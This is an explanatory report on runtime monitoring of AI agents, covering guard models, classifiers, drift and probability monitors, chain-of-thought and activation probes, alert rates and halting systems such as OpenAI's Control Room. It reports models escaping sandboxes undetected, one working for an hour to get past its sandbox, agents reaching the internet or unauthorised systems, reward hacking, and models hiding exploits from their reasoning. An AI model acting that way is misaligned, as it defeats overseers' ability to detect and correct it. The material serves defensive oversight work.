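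The experiment also supports keeping the judge separate from the agent. When Xiang and colleagues put the access rules into the hospital agent's instructions and ran it on GPT-4, it correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions, even though they had chosen questions it answered correctly without those rules. A current model would handle the extra instructions far better.

Safiron is a small model that judges an agent's whole plan before the agent starts. Huang, Hua and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 artificial plans, many with a risk deliberately inserted (*Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, 2025). On a test of 1,001 harmless and 671 risky plans, it caught 97.3% of the risky ones and classified 94.9% of all plans correctly. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless plans. It named the correct type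 of risk for 64.6% of the risky plans it caught.

GPT-5, which had no such training, caught 99.0% of the risky plans but was right about only 42.5% of all plans, so it must have flagged about 95% of the harmless ones. A guard that flagged every plan would have been right about 40.1% of them, so GPT-5 barely distinguished risky plans from harmless ones. A different prompt might have changed the result a great deal, so this doesn't show that large models make bad judges.

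Safiron also had an advantage because Huang and colleagues used the same four methods to insert risks into its training data and into the test. When human experts wrote the harmful plans instead, accuracy on two sets of 100 plans was somewhat lower but still above 90%.

Later guards judge individual tool calls, which suits agents that decide what to do as they go. *StepGuard* (2026) trains a guard model on pairs of runs that are identical up to one step, after which one continues safely and the other does not. The model has to learn which action made the run unsafe.

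GuardAgent's and Safiron's tests check for broken rules or inserted risks, not whether a particular user would have agreed to an action. Despite their wide margin of error, Anthropic's 52 real cases are better evidence on that question than thousands of artificial ones.

### Whether one model should guard another

One objection to using a language model to monitor another is that the monitor can't be verified, is open to prompt injection, and may share blind spots with an agent that had similar training. In March, both the classifier and many of the agents it judged were versions of Claude.

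Outside tests give the objection some support. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Apollo Research had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Apollo Research designed these attacks to defeat the classifier, so these miss rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they do show that someone who looks for gaps will find them.

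In a second evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because the models resisted almost all of the attacks without it. With permission checks off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models.

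The same tests included GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with auto-review. Part of that drop may come from the sandbox, which OpenAI keeps in place under auto-review, rather than from the second model. OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

The reply to the objection is that few users have a careful human reviewer to give up. Their realistic alternatives are a person who approves almost everything or no check at all. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tool security, agreed the day after Anthropic published its comparison that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results.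 He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack hidden in third-party software that the agent has an ordinary reason to run. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

The reply is partly convincing. On the evidence so far, the classifier catches far more than routine human approval does and is not affected by fatigue, but routine approval is a weak alternative. Anthropic itself says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The reply also does not address Willison's preference for restricting access, which a company can combine with a classifier.

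Some companies that use auto mode combine the classifier with fixed restrictions. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings and leave the classifier to judge the rest, according to Vorwerck. Gusto gives agents narrow permissions before the classifier judges any action. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

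### Time and computation

Every call to a judging model takes time and processing. Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the checks might slightly affect cost, delay and the amount of text processed, but gave no figures. Harmless file reads and project edits never reach the classifier. Splitting the classifier into two stages also limits the added processing, because on real traffic the first stage flagged only 8.5% of calls for the slower second stage. The second stage can reuse nearly all of the first stage's processing, since only the final instruction differs. In August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's processing.

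Safiron judged 33 plans a second on eight H100s, which are high-end chips for running AI models, and 3.7 a second on eight older A100s. These rates are for many plans processed at once, so they do not show how long one agent would wait. Fixed rules need no such hardware, which is a good reason to use them first for the clear cases.

The benefit of using a second model is that it saves employees time. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

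Wrong refusals use up some of that time, though each usually takes only one retry. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. False positives alone could therefore produce a rate like the one Gusto found, a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Vorwerck presents that rate as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but Gusto would have to check how many of the refusals were right to know.

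## Reviewing whole runs and coping with false alarms

A monitor that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a run that does serious harm. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of a $4,800 bank transfer. One transfer is normal, but five in a row to the same account suggest that somebody has split a large payment to stay under a legal limit.

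This can happen without an attacker. Marín and Chaudhary cite a two-week laboratory exercise in which agents got into loops that lasted nine days and used up computing resources. The deployment agent might open a customer's record to check that the new software displays it correctly, and a classifier should allow that. If the agent opens 40,000 records in one night, it has copied much of the customer database, even though its last request looks just like its first.

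A written rule can prevent this if someone anticipates it, for instance by limiting the number of records per run. To catch patterns that no rule covers, a monitor has to examine the whole run, or many runs together. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. Reviewing whole runs therefore depends mostly on statistics and judgement, and both produce false alarms.

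### Comparison with normal behaviour

Intrusion detection systems have long raised alarms when activity departs from normal, and an operator can apply the same idea to an agent. The operator takes a set of past runs that seem harmless and calculates the share of tool calls of each kind, which becomes the baseline. The monitor calculates the same shares for recent activity and measures the difference. A lasting change, called drift, can come from a model update, a reworded instruction or an attacker, even when nobody has changed the agent's code.

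RiskGate, the system that Marín and Chaudhary propose, measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. In its usual form it is

D = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the recent share of one kind of call and q_i is its share in the baseline. D is zero when the shares are identical, and it rises quickly when the agent often does something it used to do rarely.

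In the following example, the deployment agent makes 200 tool calls on each of two days. On the first day, its user has asked it to move data to new servers. On the second, it does its usual work but uses the billing key once, making one server call in place of a file read.

| Kind of tool call | Baseline | Day with a new task | Day with one misuse of the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 60% | 30% | 59.5% |
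| Editing files | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Contacting servers | 10% | 40% | 10.5% |
| Divergence from the baseline | 0 | 0.35 | 0.0001 |

The harmless day scores over 2,000 times higher than the harmful one. Chance alone would produce an average score of about 0.005 over 200 calls, so no threshold could pick out the misuse.

Baselines work best for systems that do the same work every day, such as a program that pays invoices. A coding agent has no stable normal behaviour to compare with, because it gets new tasks daily and companies use it partly for things nobody has asked of it before. Frequent updates to the baseline reduce false alarms, but then an agent whose behaviour changes slowly never departs far from it. Marín and Chaudhary describe attackers who learn a monitor's limits and stay just inside them, and a baseline that follows recent activity would help them.

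What a monitor counts makes a large difference. The mix of tool calls changes with every task, but the set of accounts an agent logs in with should change much less. If the deployment agent has never logged in as the billing service in 5,000 runs, its first such login is worth reviewing whatever the task. Comparing a run with other runs on similar tasks also helps if there are enough of them.

RiskGate adds up estimates of three risks that a single action does not reveal: drift, unequal treatment of different groups of people, and suspicious sequences of actions such as the repeated transfers. It allows an action only if its estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly exceeds this sum by a margin. The sum makes sense only if all three estimates use the same scale, which is hard to arrange without data on how often each risk leads to harm.

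RiskGate's automatic adjustments can tighten limits but never loosen them, so an attacker cannot gradually train the system to loosen them. But with a coding agent, each harmless change of task might leave the limits tighter than before, until a person resets them. Marín and Chaudhary say they prefer false alarms to missed harm, yet the system that learns RiskGate's thresholds penalizes a false positive by 2 and a false negative by 1. On the usual reading of those terms, these penalties push the thresholds toward missing harm.

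Marín and Chaudhary argue that drift matters within about a hundred operations. They cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which task success fell by 42% and the decline typically began after 73 interactions. A coding agent can make that many tool calls in one session. But they have left measurements of RiskGate itself to later work, so there is no evidence yet of how much harm it would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

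### Estimating the risk ahead

A monitor can also estimate how likely a run is to become unsafe. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that learns from past runs how often each situation led to an unsafe one. In its example, a household agent is allowed to leave the kitchen for at most 10 minutes at a time while the stove is on. A simple check of that rule reports a violation when the 10 minutes are over. ProbGuard is meant to intervene earlier, for instance when the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on.

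ProbGuard reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state, and ProbGuard counts the moves between states in past runs. In one example, 31 of the 184 moves from "in the kitchen, stove off" led to "stove on", so ProbGuard estimates the chance of that move at about 17%. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

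Suppose past runs of the deployment agent show that, after a server refuses access, the agent comes across another service's key 20% of the time and otherwise finishes safely. When it finds a key, it uses the key 30% of the time. Right after the refusal, the chance of misuse is therefore 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, and the chance of staying safe is 94%. Once the agent finds the key, the chance of staying safe drops to 70%. A monitor that intervenes when this chance is below 90% would do nothing at the refusal and step in when the agent finds the key, before it logs in anywhere.

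A possible move may never appear in past runs. If the agent found a key 20 times and never used it, plain counting would put the chance of misuse at zero. To avoid this, ProbGuard can add one imaginary case to the count for each possible move. With two possible moves, the estimated chance of misuse becomes 1 in 22, or about 4.5%.

Wang and Wei also calculate how many past runs the monitor needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that its estimate of the chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true value. This takes between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the driving system they tested and, under a stricter form of the guarantee, between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent. They used 30 runs per scenario in both cases, so they acknowledge that none of their results carries the guarantee.

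Even with enough runs, the guarantee is too loose for rare harms. An agent with an estimated 94% chance of staying safe could have a true chance of 84%. The guarantee also holds only if the chosen facts capture everything relevant. If the state does not record whether the agent has already read a secret, the Markov chain cannot distinguish an agent that has read one from an agent that has not, and more data will not correct this.

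The driving test used Apollo, which runs on hand-written code and neural networks other than language models. ProbGuard had to predict traffic violations and collisions in seven simulated scenarios. Separate safe scenarios showed how often it raised false alarms.

| Intervene when the chance of staying safe falls below | Longest average warning | Shortest average warning | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
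| 30% | 15.84 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 23.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 38.66 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 100% |

The 15.84-second warning was ProbGuard's best result at the only setting without false alarms. At that setting, warnings averaged about 7 seconds across the seven scenarios, and three came less than a second ahead. A warning of 0.01 seconds is shorter than the 0.1 seconds one check takes. The 38.66-second warning has little value because, at the setting that produced it, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

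The household test did use a language model, the small GPT-4o mini from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.6% of the agent's runs became unsafe and it completed 59.4% of its tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent whenever it estimated the chance of safety at below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but completed tasks fell to 10.4%. For every 100 runs, the monitor prevented 38 unsafe ones, and the agent completed 49 fewer tasks.

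Warning the agent and letting it reconsider worked much better at the same threshold. Unsafe runs fell by 65%, to 14.1%, while the agent still completed 47.7% of its tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite this reduction as evidence that runtime monitoring works, but it comes from one experiment with a weak model. A warning may well lead an agent to correct an honest mistake, but it helps only if the agent wants to avoid the harm, so it may not stop one that has decided to use the billing key despite knowing who owns it.

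Once ProbGuard has calculated the risk for each state, it takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision with 32 states. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states. Five facts give up to 32 states, and 20 can give more than a million, most of which would never occur in the recorded runs. A kitchen has few relevant facts compared with a company's network, so the method probably suits narrow, repetitive work better than general coding. It also needs an expert to define which states are unsafe.

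### Written reasoning as evidence

An agent's purpose is often unclear from its actions alone. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it. If the deployment agent writes "this key belongs to billing, but it should work", an investigator can rule out an honest mistake. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were about as open in their reasoning.

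In July 2025 Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called models' chains of thought a unique opportunity to monitor them for an intent to misbehave. They warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect that opportunity. The outlook was still fairly good eight months later, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

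More recent findings are worse. Taylor and colleagues report that some of the foundations of oversight are weakening faster than AISI expected in May 2026, when it set out how they were likely to erode. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. As models do more without writing, the absence of a plan from their written reasoning becomes weaker evidence that they had no plan.

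Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The study measured this ability but has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to.

Monitors that check only actions also did worse with newer models. In a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The developer's safeguards were off. The model refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

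OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines the causes of the decline using two indirect measures: how much a model can do without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. The first increases as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. If so, the decline is largely a side effect of making models more capable, and developers are unlikely to stop doing that.

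Some of the damage is avoidable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for exploiting the scoring was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with exploits became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of exploits in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of exploits that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

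Suppose the model exploited the scoring 100 times at the start and 126 times at the end, in line with the 26% increase. It would have mentioned 89 of the exploits at the start and 80 at the end. A developer who counted only disclosed exploits would see a fall of about 10% and might conclude that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the number of mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though it comes from one small run.

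Developers can also fail to notice that a model has this ability. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because no test for it existed yet. A company that relies on reading an agent's reasoning should therefore measure this control in each new model.

### Activity inside the model

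As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is doing a particular thing. It works even if the model writes nothing down, and it takes little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, started with simple artificial examples of code. It averaged the activations for examples that involved cheating and for examples that did not, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a monitor can measure how far a new activation lies along it.

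In a made-up example with only two numbers per activation, the cheating examples average (3, 1) and the honest ones (1, 1). The difference between these averages, (2, 0), is the direction, and only its first number affects the score. To score a new activation, the monitor multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. An activation of (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, much closer to the cheating average of 6 than to the honest average of 2. The same arithmetic applies to real activations, which have thousands of numbers.

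To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for passages that produced the strongest signal. One described manufacturers that designed computers to be fast only in speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in its images to cheat at its task. These passages have little in common with the code examples except cheating, which is fairly strong evidence that the direction represents cheating in general.

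The same result points to a likely source of false alarms. If a passage about cheating can trigger the signal, a probe may also respond when an honest agent reads about cheating, for example while checking a colleague's code for it. A company would have to test the probe on such work before relying on its alerts.

Goodfire ran three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. It defines reward hacking broadly, including reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. The figures therefore do not mean that these models sabotage or deceive in most of their work. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by a language model reading the written reasoning, and that they worked well on material quite different from their training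 examples.

Probes are therefore a promising addition as written reasoning becomes less reliable, but they have limits. A company that uses a model through its developer's online service usually cannot access the activations, so only the developer can run the probe. Whoever builds the probe also has to know what to look for. A probe for reward hacking might not respond at all when the deployment agent uses the billing key, because no grader is involved. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not yet understand their limits well.

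### Why most alerts are false

Any of these methods can flag a harmful run, but harm is so rare that most alerts may be false. In an example from University of Texas lecture slides, 1% of the connections to a network are attacks, and a detector judges both attacks and harmless connections correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 connections, it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so 92% of its alerts are false. People tend to expect 90% of its alerts to be correct. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy because it ignores how common attacks are.

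Harmful actions by agents are probably much rarer than 1 in 100. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor with the error rates that Anthropic measured for its two-stage classifier in March, 0.4% for false positives and 17% for false negatives, would catch 83 of the harmful actions and flag about 4,000 harmless ones. Only about 2% of its alerts would be for harmful actions.

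Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The following variations on the example bear this out:

| Monitor | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 83 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| Misses nothing | 100 | 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Flags a tenth as many harmless actions | 83 | 400 | 17% |

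For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 12,000 harmless actions. The share of alerts that are real also depends heavily on what the monitor is meant to detect. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, as in the lowest of Goodfire's figures, and a monitor had the same error rates on whole runs, more than 99% of its alerts would be correct. A detector that works very well during training, where cheating is common, could therefore overwhelm its users with false alarms in ordinary use.

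How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. When a monitor wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually only has to retry, so 4,000 wrong refusals in a million actions are tolerable. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each alert, the 4,083 alerts take 340 hours, nearly all spent on harmless actions. The Texas slides warn that people may end up ignoring such a system or switching it off.

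### Adding stages of review

A second stage examines only what the first has flagged, so it can be slower and more careful. Anthropic's classifier already works this way, and its published error rates show the effect of the second stage. The last row of the table adds a review of the whole run, assuming it filters alerts about as well as Anthropic's second stage, keeping 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones.

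| Stages | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of the classifier | 93 | 85,000 | 0.1% |
| Both stages of the classifier | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| Both stages and a review of the whole run | 75 | 200 | 27% |

Reviewing the remaining 275 alerts at five minutes each would take a person 23 hours instead of 340. Each stage multiplies the ratio of real to false alerts by the same factor, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18, so several moderately good stages can together reach a ratio that no single detector can.

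The calculation assumes that the new stage makes different mistakes from the earlier ones. If it uses the same model and the same information, it will tend to repeat their mistakes. A stage that kept 90% of the false alerts as well as 90% of the real ones would leave the share at 2%. The review therefore needs evidence that the classifier did not have. In the deployment example, the file that names the key's owner would settle the matter, and the agent's written reasoning or its actions after logging in might too. But reading tool results exposes the reviewer to planted text.

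Combining several weak alerts from one run also helps. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alert is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting before responding. A company running agents might wait until several actions in one run have raised alerts.

Suppose the million actions come from 5,000 runs of 200 actions each, and 20 of those runs contain five harmful actions each. A reviewer who opens every run with at least one alert will open about 2,750 harmless runs, and fewer than 1% of the opened runs will contain harmful actions. If the reviewer opens only runs with at least three alerts, the number of harmless runs opened falls to about 235, and the reviewer still opens at least 19 of the 20 harmful ones. About 7.5% of the opened runs then contain harmful actions.

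These figures hold only if errors within a run are independent, which is an optimistic assumption. An unusual but harmless task may trigger repeated false alerts, and if the classifier misses an agent misusing a key once, it will probably miss the same kind of misuse again. Waiting for more alerts also fails to prevent harm that takes a single action. The deployment agent might use the billing key once in 200 calls, raise one alert and never reach the threshold. A company should wait for more evidence only when it can undo the damage, and otherwise respond to an alert at once.

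Later stages cannot catch what the first one missed. In the example, the classifier lets 17 harmful actions through and the whole-run review wrongly dismisses another 8, so the system misses 25 of the 100. Finding the 17 requires looking at runs that raised no alert. A random sample of 1% of the unflagged actions would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. Random sampling is a slow way to find rare harm, although a large enough sample can show that harm is not common. A second detector that covers every run and uses different evidence is more likely to find the missed actions. A developer that runs its own models can use probes, which add little computation to each run, and send whatever they flag to the slower stages.

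## From an alert to stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Suppose a monitor blocks the call in which the deployment agent presents the billing key. The agent is still running and still has a copy of the key, and it may already have used the key in a call the monitor missed. A person or a program has to deal with these three problems.

### The steps in order

| Step | What software can do at once | What needs a person |
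|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Reject the call that presents the key | Approving an exception |
| Pause the run | Stop further tool calls and freeze the sandbox | Deciding whether to resume |
| Withdraw credentials | Cancel the agent's own temporary credentials | Replacing the billing key |
| Stop related agents | Pause every agent that has used the same key | Deciding how much further to go |
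| Preserve the record | Copy the logs and the disk | Working out what happened |
| Undo changes | Restore files from version control | Checking what later work depends on them |
| Notify those affected | Page the staff on duty | Telling customers, other companies and authorities |

Refusing an action can be automatic because after a mistaken refusal the agent usually only has to retry once. But a blocked agent may keep trying. OpenAI describes telling a research model to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, when the task's own instructions said to publish them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model followed the task's instructions. It spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then published, whereas earlier models had given up. An hour of failed attempts gives a monitor plenty of time to pause a run, if the operator has set it to do so after repeated attempts.

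Pausing the agent is a better first response than ending the run, because a paused agent can resume if the alert was false. The pause has to cover the whole sandbox. If the harness only stops accepting tool calls, a script the agent started earlier will keep running.

Copies of the key also keep working while the agent is paused. The company can cancel the agent's own credentials automatically, but cancelling the billing key without a replacement would stop the billing service from taking payments. Someone also has to end any sessions that the agent opened with the key, since these may stay open after the key is cancelled.

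Other agents may have the same key or have read the same planted text. In AISI's tests, later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind, so stopping the earlier one would not have been enough. Software can find agents that used the same credential, but a person has to judge whether agents are linked when the evidence is less definite.

Staff should save the record before they repair anything. Restoring a server from a backup erases whatever the agent wrote there, including evidence of what else it did. The repair can also do damage. For example, restoring yesterday's database removes today's orders. Staff should notify those affected without waiting for the repair, because another company may need to cancel its own credentials.

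### What a delay costs

The number of actions an agent takes before it stops is its speed multiplied by the delay. Two actions a second is fast for one agent, though a group can easily reach it, so the table also gives a slower rate of one action every 12 seconds. That is the average rate for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face counted over two and a half days.

| Delay | At two actions a second | At one action every 12 seconds |
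|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 70 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 3,600 | 150 |
| 2.5 hours | 18,000 | 750 |

The count can understate the harm because later actions may build on an earlier mistake. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it.

How much delay a company can accept depends on whether it can undo the agent's actions. If the deployment agent makes 3,600 unwanted edits to source files in half an hour, version control can restore the old text, although separating those edits from colleagues' may take a while. If it sends emails containing customers' details at the same rate, nobody can retrieve them, and 70 will have gone out even if the company stops the agent after 35 seconds.

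A reviewing monitor is therefore enough only if

time to notice + time to stop + time to repair < time during which repair is possible

If a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days, a review the next morning leaves ample time to recover them. A bank transfer that the company can cancel for ten minutes needs a much faster response. When an action leaves no time to reverse it, such as publishing a secret, only a monitor that can block the action before it happens can prevent the harm.

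A company can also give itself more time to respond, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes or moving files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them. More actions can then run without waiting for approval, provided somebody notices a problem in time. A ten-minute hold is of little use if the monitor takes half an hour to raise an alert.

### Time to notice and time to stop

On September 20, 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs reached the public internet from its sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

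At two actions a second, an agent would take 1,440 actions in the 12 minutes before the alert and 18,000 between the alert and the halt. Better detection could have prevented at most the first 1,440. If staff had halted the run within 35 seconds of acknowledging the alert, the total would have been about 1,870 actions, most of them taken before anyone knew there was a problem.

In other cases nearly all the delay comes before the alert. TechTarget reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One reportedly went undetected for months, so a faster halt would have made almost no difference.

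OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) set targets for how quickly to raise an alert and how quickly to respond. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it goes to the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to either establish that it is false or pause the activity. If both periods run to their limits and the halt takes another 35 seconds, an agent working at two actions a second will take 7,270 actions, only 70 of them during the halt.

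Noticing a problem sooner takes computing power. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it covered, though the figure varied widely between workloads.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research infrastructure. The system covers training, tests, data processing and other research work that runs a model. OpenAI reports that it halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

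凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI stops a running job. OpenAI's monitoring models can raise an alert or pause a job themselves, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if Control Room has marked the job as stopped. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is working to make halts immediate.

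This method does not need the agent's cooperation, because the agent's loop stops when it receives no model output. The check also runs outside the sandbox, so even an agent with full control of its sandbox cannot grant itself permission.

Control Room is built to fail closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, requests for model output fail until it is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself. However, a fault in this one service can stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once.

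The 35 seconds start only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so Control Room would have helped little on September 20 if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding. Ending a job's model output also does not by itself end a script that is already running, cancel a stolen key or stop an agent in another job. Network restrictions have to handle some of these problems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

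By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research. It does not cover the company's public services, where OpenAI says it already has ways to withdraw a model in an emergency. A business that runs its own agents would need an equivalent in its own harness.

### AIR: repair inside the agent's loop

AIR, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in February 2026, also handles the later steps. After each tool call, it selects the rules that apply to that tool. Each rule describes an incident and how to repair the damage. Under one rule, an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder must delete the copy and then confirm that the folder contains no other sensitive files.

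The agent itself decides whether the incident has happened by reviewing its recent actions and inspecting the environment. If it has, the agent carries out the repair with its ordinary tools, and AIR ends the original task. The agent then writes the new rule mentioned earlier, which applies to its future plans.

AIR checks each action before the agent takes the next one, so a slow check does not let further actions through. But by the time of the check, the action that caused the incident has already taken effect. A check took about 7 seconds for the coding agent. If a monitor outside the loop took that long, an agent taking two actions a second would take about 14 more before the check finished.

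Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that writes and runs code, one that handles objects in a simulated home, and one that uses a web browser. They gave the agents risky tasks, wrote rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, and judged by hand whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. Many tasks caused no incident because the agent refused or failed.

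| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented by a new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 considered repairable | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

Xiao and colleagues counted 122 repairs and treated the other 445 coding incidents, 78% of the total, as impossible to undo. Some of these incidents were flawed programs that someone could simply delete, so the true share is probably lower. Others involved sensitive files that the agent deleted or posted online. AIR can only help prevent harms like these from happening again, so it cannot replace a blocking monitor.

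When the agent had to work out repairs without written instructions, success fell from 92% to 81% in the household and from 98% to 77% of detected incidents in the browser. Repairs also took about 30% longer. A company should therefore decide in advance how to cancel a key or restore a database, even if an agent will do the work.

Xiao and colleagues also ran samples of the risky tasks three times, keeping the new rules from each round. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0 for the coding agent, from 67 to 5 to 2 in the household, and from 8 to 1 to 0 in the browser. However, none of these tasks was harmless, so a rule that blocked everything would have done just as well.

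Separate checks on 50 harmless household tasks and 35 harmless browser tasks produced no false alarms. This is encouraging, but 85 tasks are too few to show that the false-positive rate is low. If the tasks were independent, the true rate could still be about 3.5%, which would be far too high where real incidents are rare. The browser agent also failed 27 of its 35 tasks for other reasons, so it may not have reached the steps most likely to cause a false alarm. AIR made harmless tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

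AIR's main weakness as a security measure is that the agent investigates itself. An agent that used the billing key by mistake may well notice and repair the problem. But an agent that knew whose key it was using has already decided that this was acceptable, and one under an attacker's control might report that nothing happened. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person or a second check. Even an honest agent may make things worse by repeating a repair that does not work, a risk that Venkata has studied in automated incident response. Limiting repair attempts would reduce that risk.

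GPT-5 could also write AIR's initial rules, but the detection rate for the coding agent then fell to about 85%. Some of these rules required impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file that had no backup, so people still need to check them.

### The cost of wrong halts

A halt can cost more than the incident it prevents. If p is the chance that an alert is real, C is the cost of a wrong halt and D is the damage that a correct halt avoids, halting is worthwhile on average when

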